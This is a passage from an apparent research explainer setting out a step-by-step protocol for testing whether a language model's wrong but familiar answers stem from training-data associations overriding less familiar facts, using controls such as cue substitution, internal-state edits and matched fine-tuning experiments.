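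The result applies to readings from inside a model, not directly to its final ranking. Training pushes every model's final predictions towards the same text, so different models' answers should match more closely than the tokens that happen to describe their internal states. But an experimenter shouldn't treat a particular token in an intermediate layer as the name of a stored fact. It is safer to compare groups of words, such as several singers and several politicians, and to repeat the test on models trained from different seeds where available.

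### A test protocol

The following steps combine these controls and are ordered roughly from least to most effort. If a token fails an early step, the later ones are unnecessary.

1. Write down the right answer before running the model, including every acceptable form of it, and do the same for the familiar version of the prompt. Score whole answers, or choose answers with different first tokens. This excludes cases like "Paris", where the persistent answer is correct, and cases where the prompt is ambiguous.

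2. Show that the model can produce the right answer. Ask for it in several other wordings that don't contain it, and set the required number of correct answers in advance. This excludes missing knowledge. One correct answer out of many samples could be a lucky guess, so it is better to require the model to answer correctly most of the time.

3. Replace the cue with several matched words, and then replace the background while keeping the cue. A background association predicts that the familiar answer will survive changes to "singer" but not the replacement of "North Korea" with an invented country. The first set of changes excludes damage from deletion or masking, and the second excludes a preference that has nothing to do with the background. Adding a content-free prompt shows how strong such a preference is.

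4. Make the same changes to prompts that the model answers correctly, matched for length and for the gap between the top two answers. This excludes ordinary insensitivity. The familiar answer has to persist more often than right answers usually do, or the cue has to have less effect than the same cue has with other backgrounds.

5. Replace any word in the prompt that also appears in the familiar answer with a synonym. If that isn't possible, insert the word into an unrelated sentence and measure the boost. This excludes copying as the main cause if the familiar answer still leads after one subtracts the boost.

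6. Find out how often the training text connects the background with each answer. For a model with public training data, researchers can count this, as Zhang and colleagues did with Dolma, and compare the counts with how common each answer is overall. This excludes explanations in which the familiar answer wasn't more strongly tied to the background in training. For a closed model, an experimenter can only estimate the counts from other text, so this step will be weaker.

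7. Change the suspected association and check whether the answer changes as predicted. This excludes the possibility that the association exists but isn't what produces the answer.

The last step needs its own controls because Huang and Liu's edits changed answers that weren't based on any fact. Weakening the link between North Korea and Kim Jong Un should raise the probability of the correct singer more than that of other plausible names, including on prompts not used to find the edit. Edits of the same size to unrelated associations should have a smaller effect.

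The result also depends on which word is edited. In Tuomi's "hot dog" example, replacing the internal state at "hot" from layer 2 onwards only lowered the probability of a food word from 0.16 to 0.13. Replacing the state at "dog" in the same layer reduced it to zero. The model had already passed the meaning of "hot" on to "dog", so an experimenter who edited only "hot" could have concluded that the word didn't matter. Similarly, an edit at "singer" might fail because a later word already carries the information.

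Testing one component at a time can also miss a joint effect. Tuomi separated the difference between "hot dog" and "cold dog" into parts that included how edible the subject was and how much it resembled a pet. At layer 20, increasing the edibility part for "cold dog" gave food words only 3% of the probability shared between food and animal words, and reducing the pet part gave them 1%. Making both changes gave them 98%. If an override depends on two associations, such as fame and North Korea, removing either one alone might not correct the answer.

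When the facts are invented, an experimenter can avoid these difficulties by changing the training data instead of the model's internal state. The experimenter fine-tunes several copies of one model on the same less familiar facts, using the same number of examples for each copy. Half of the copies also get as many examples of the familiar facts as of the less familiar ones, and the other half get many times as many. Extra examples of unrelated facts keep the total amount of training equal across copies. If both groups can give the right answer in other wordings but only the second group gives the familiar answer to the subordinate prompts, the imbalance in training caused the override.
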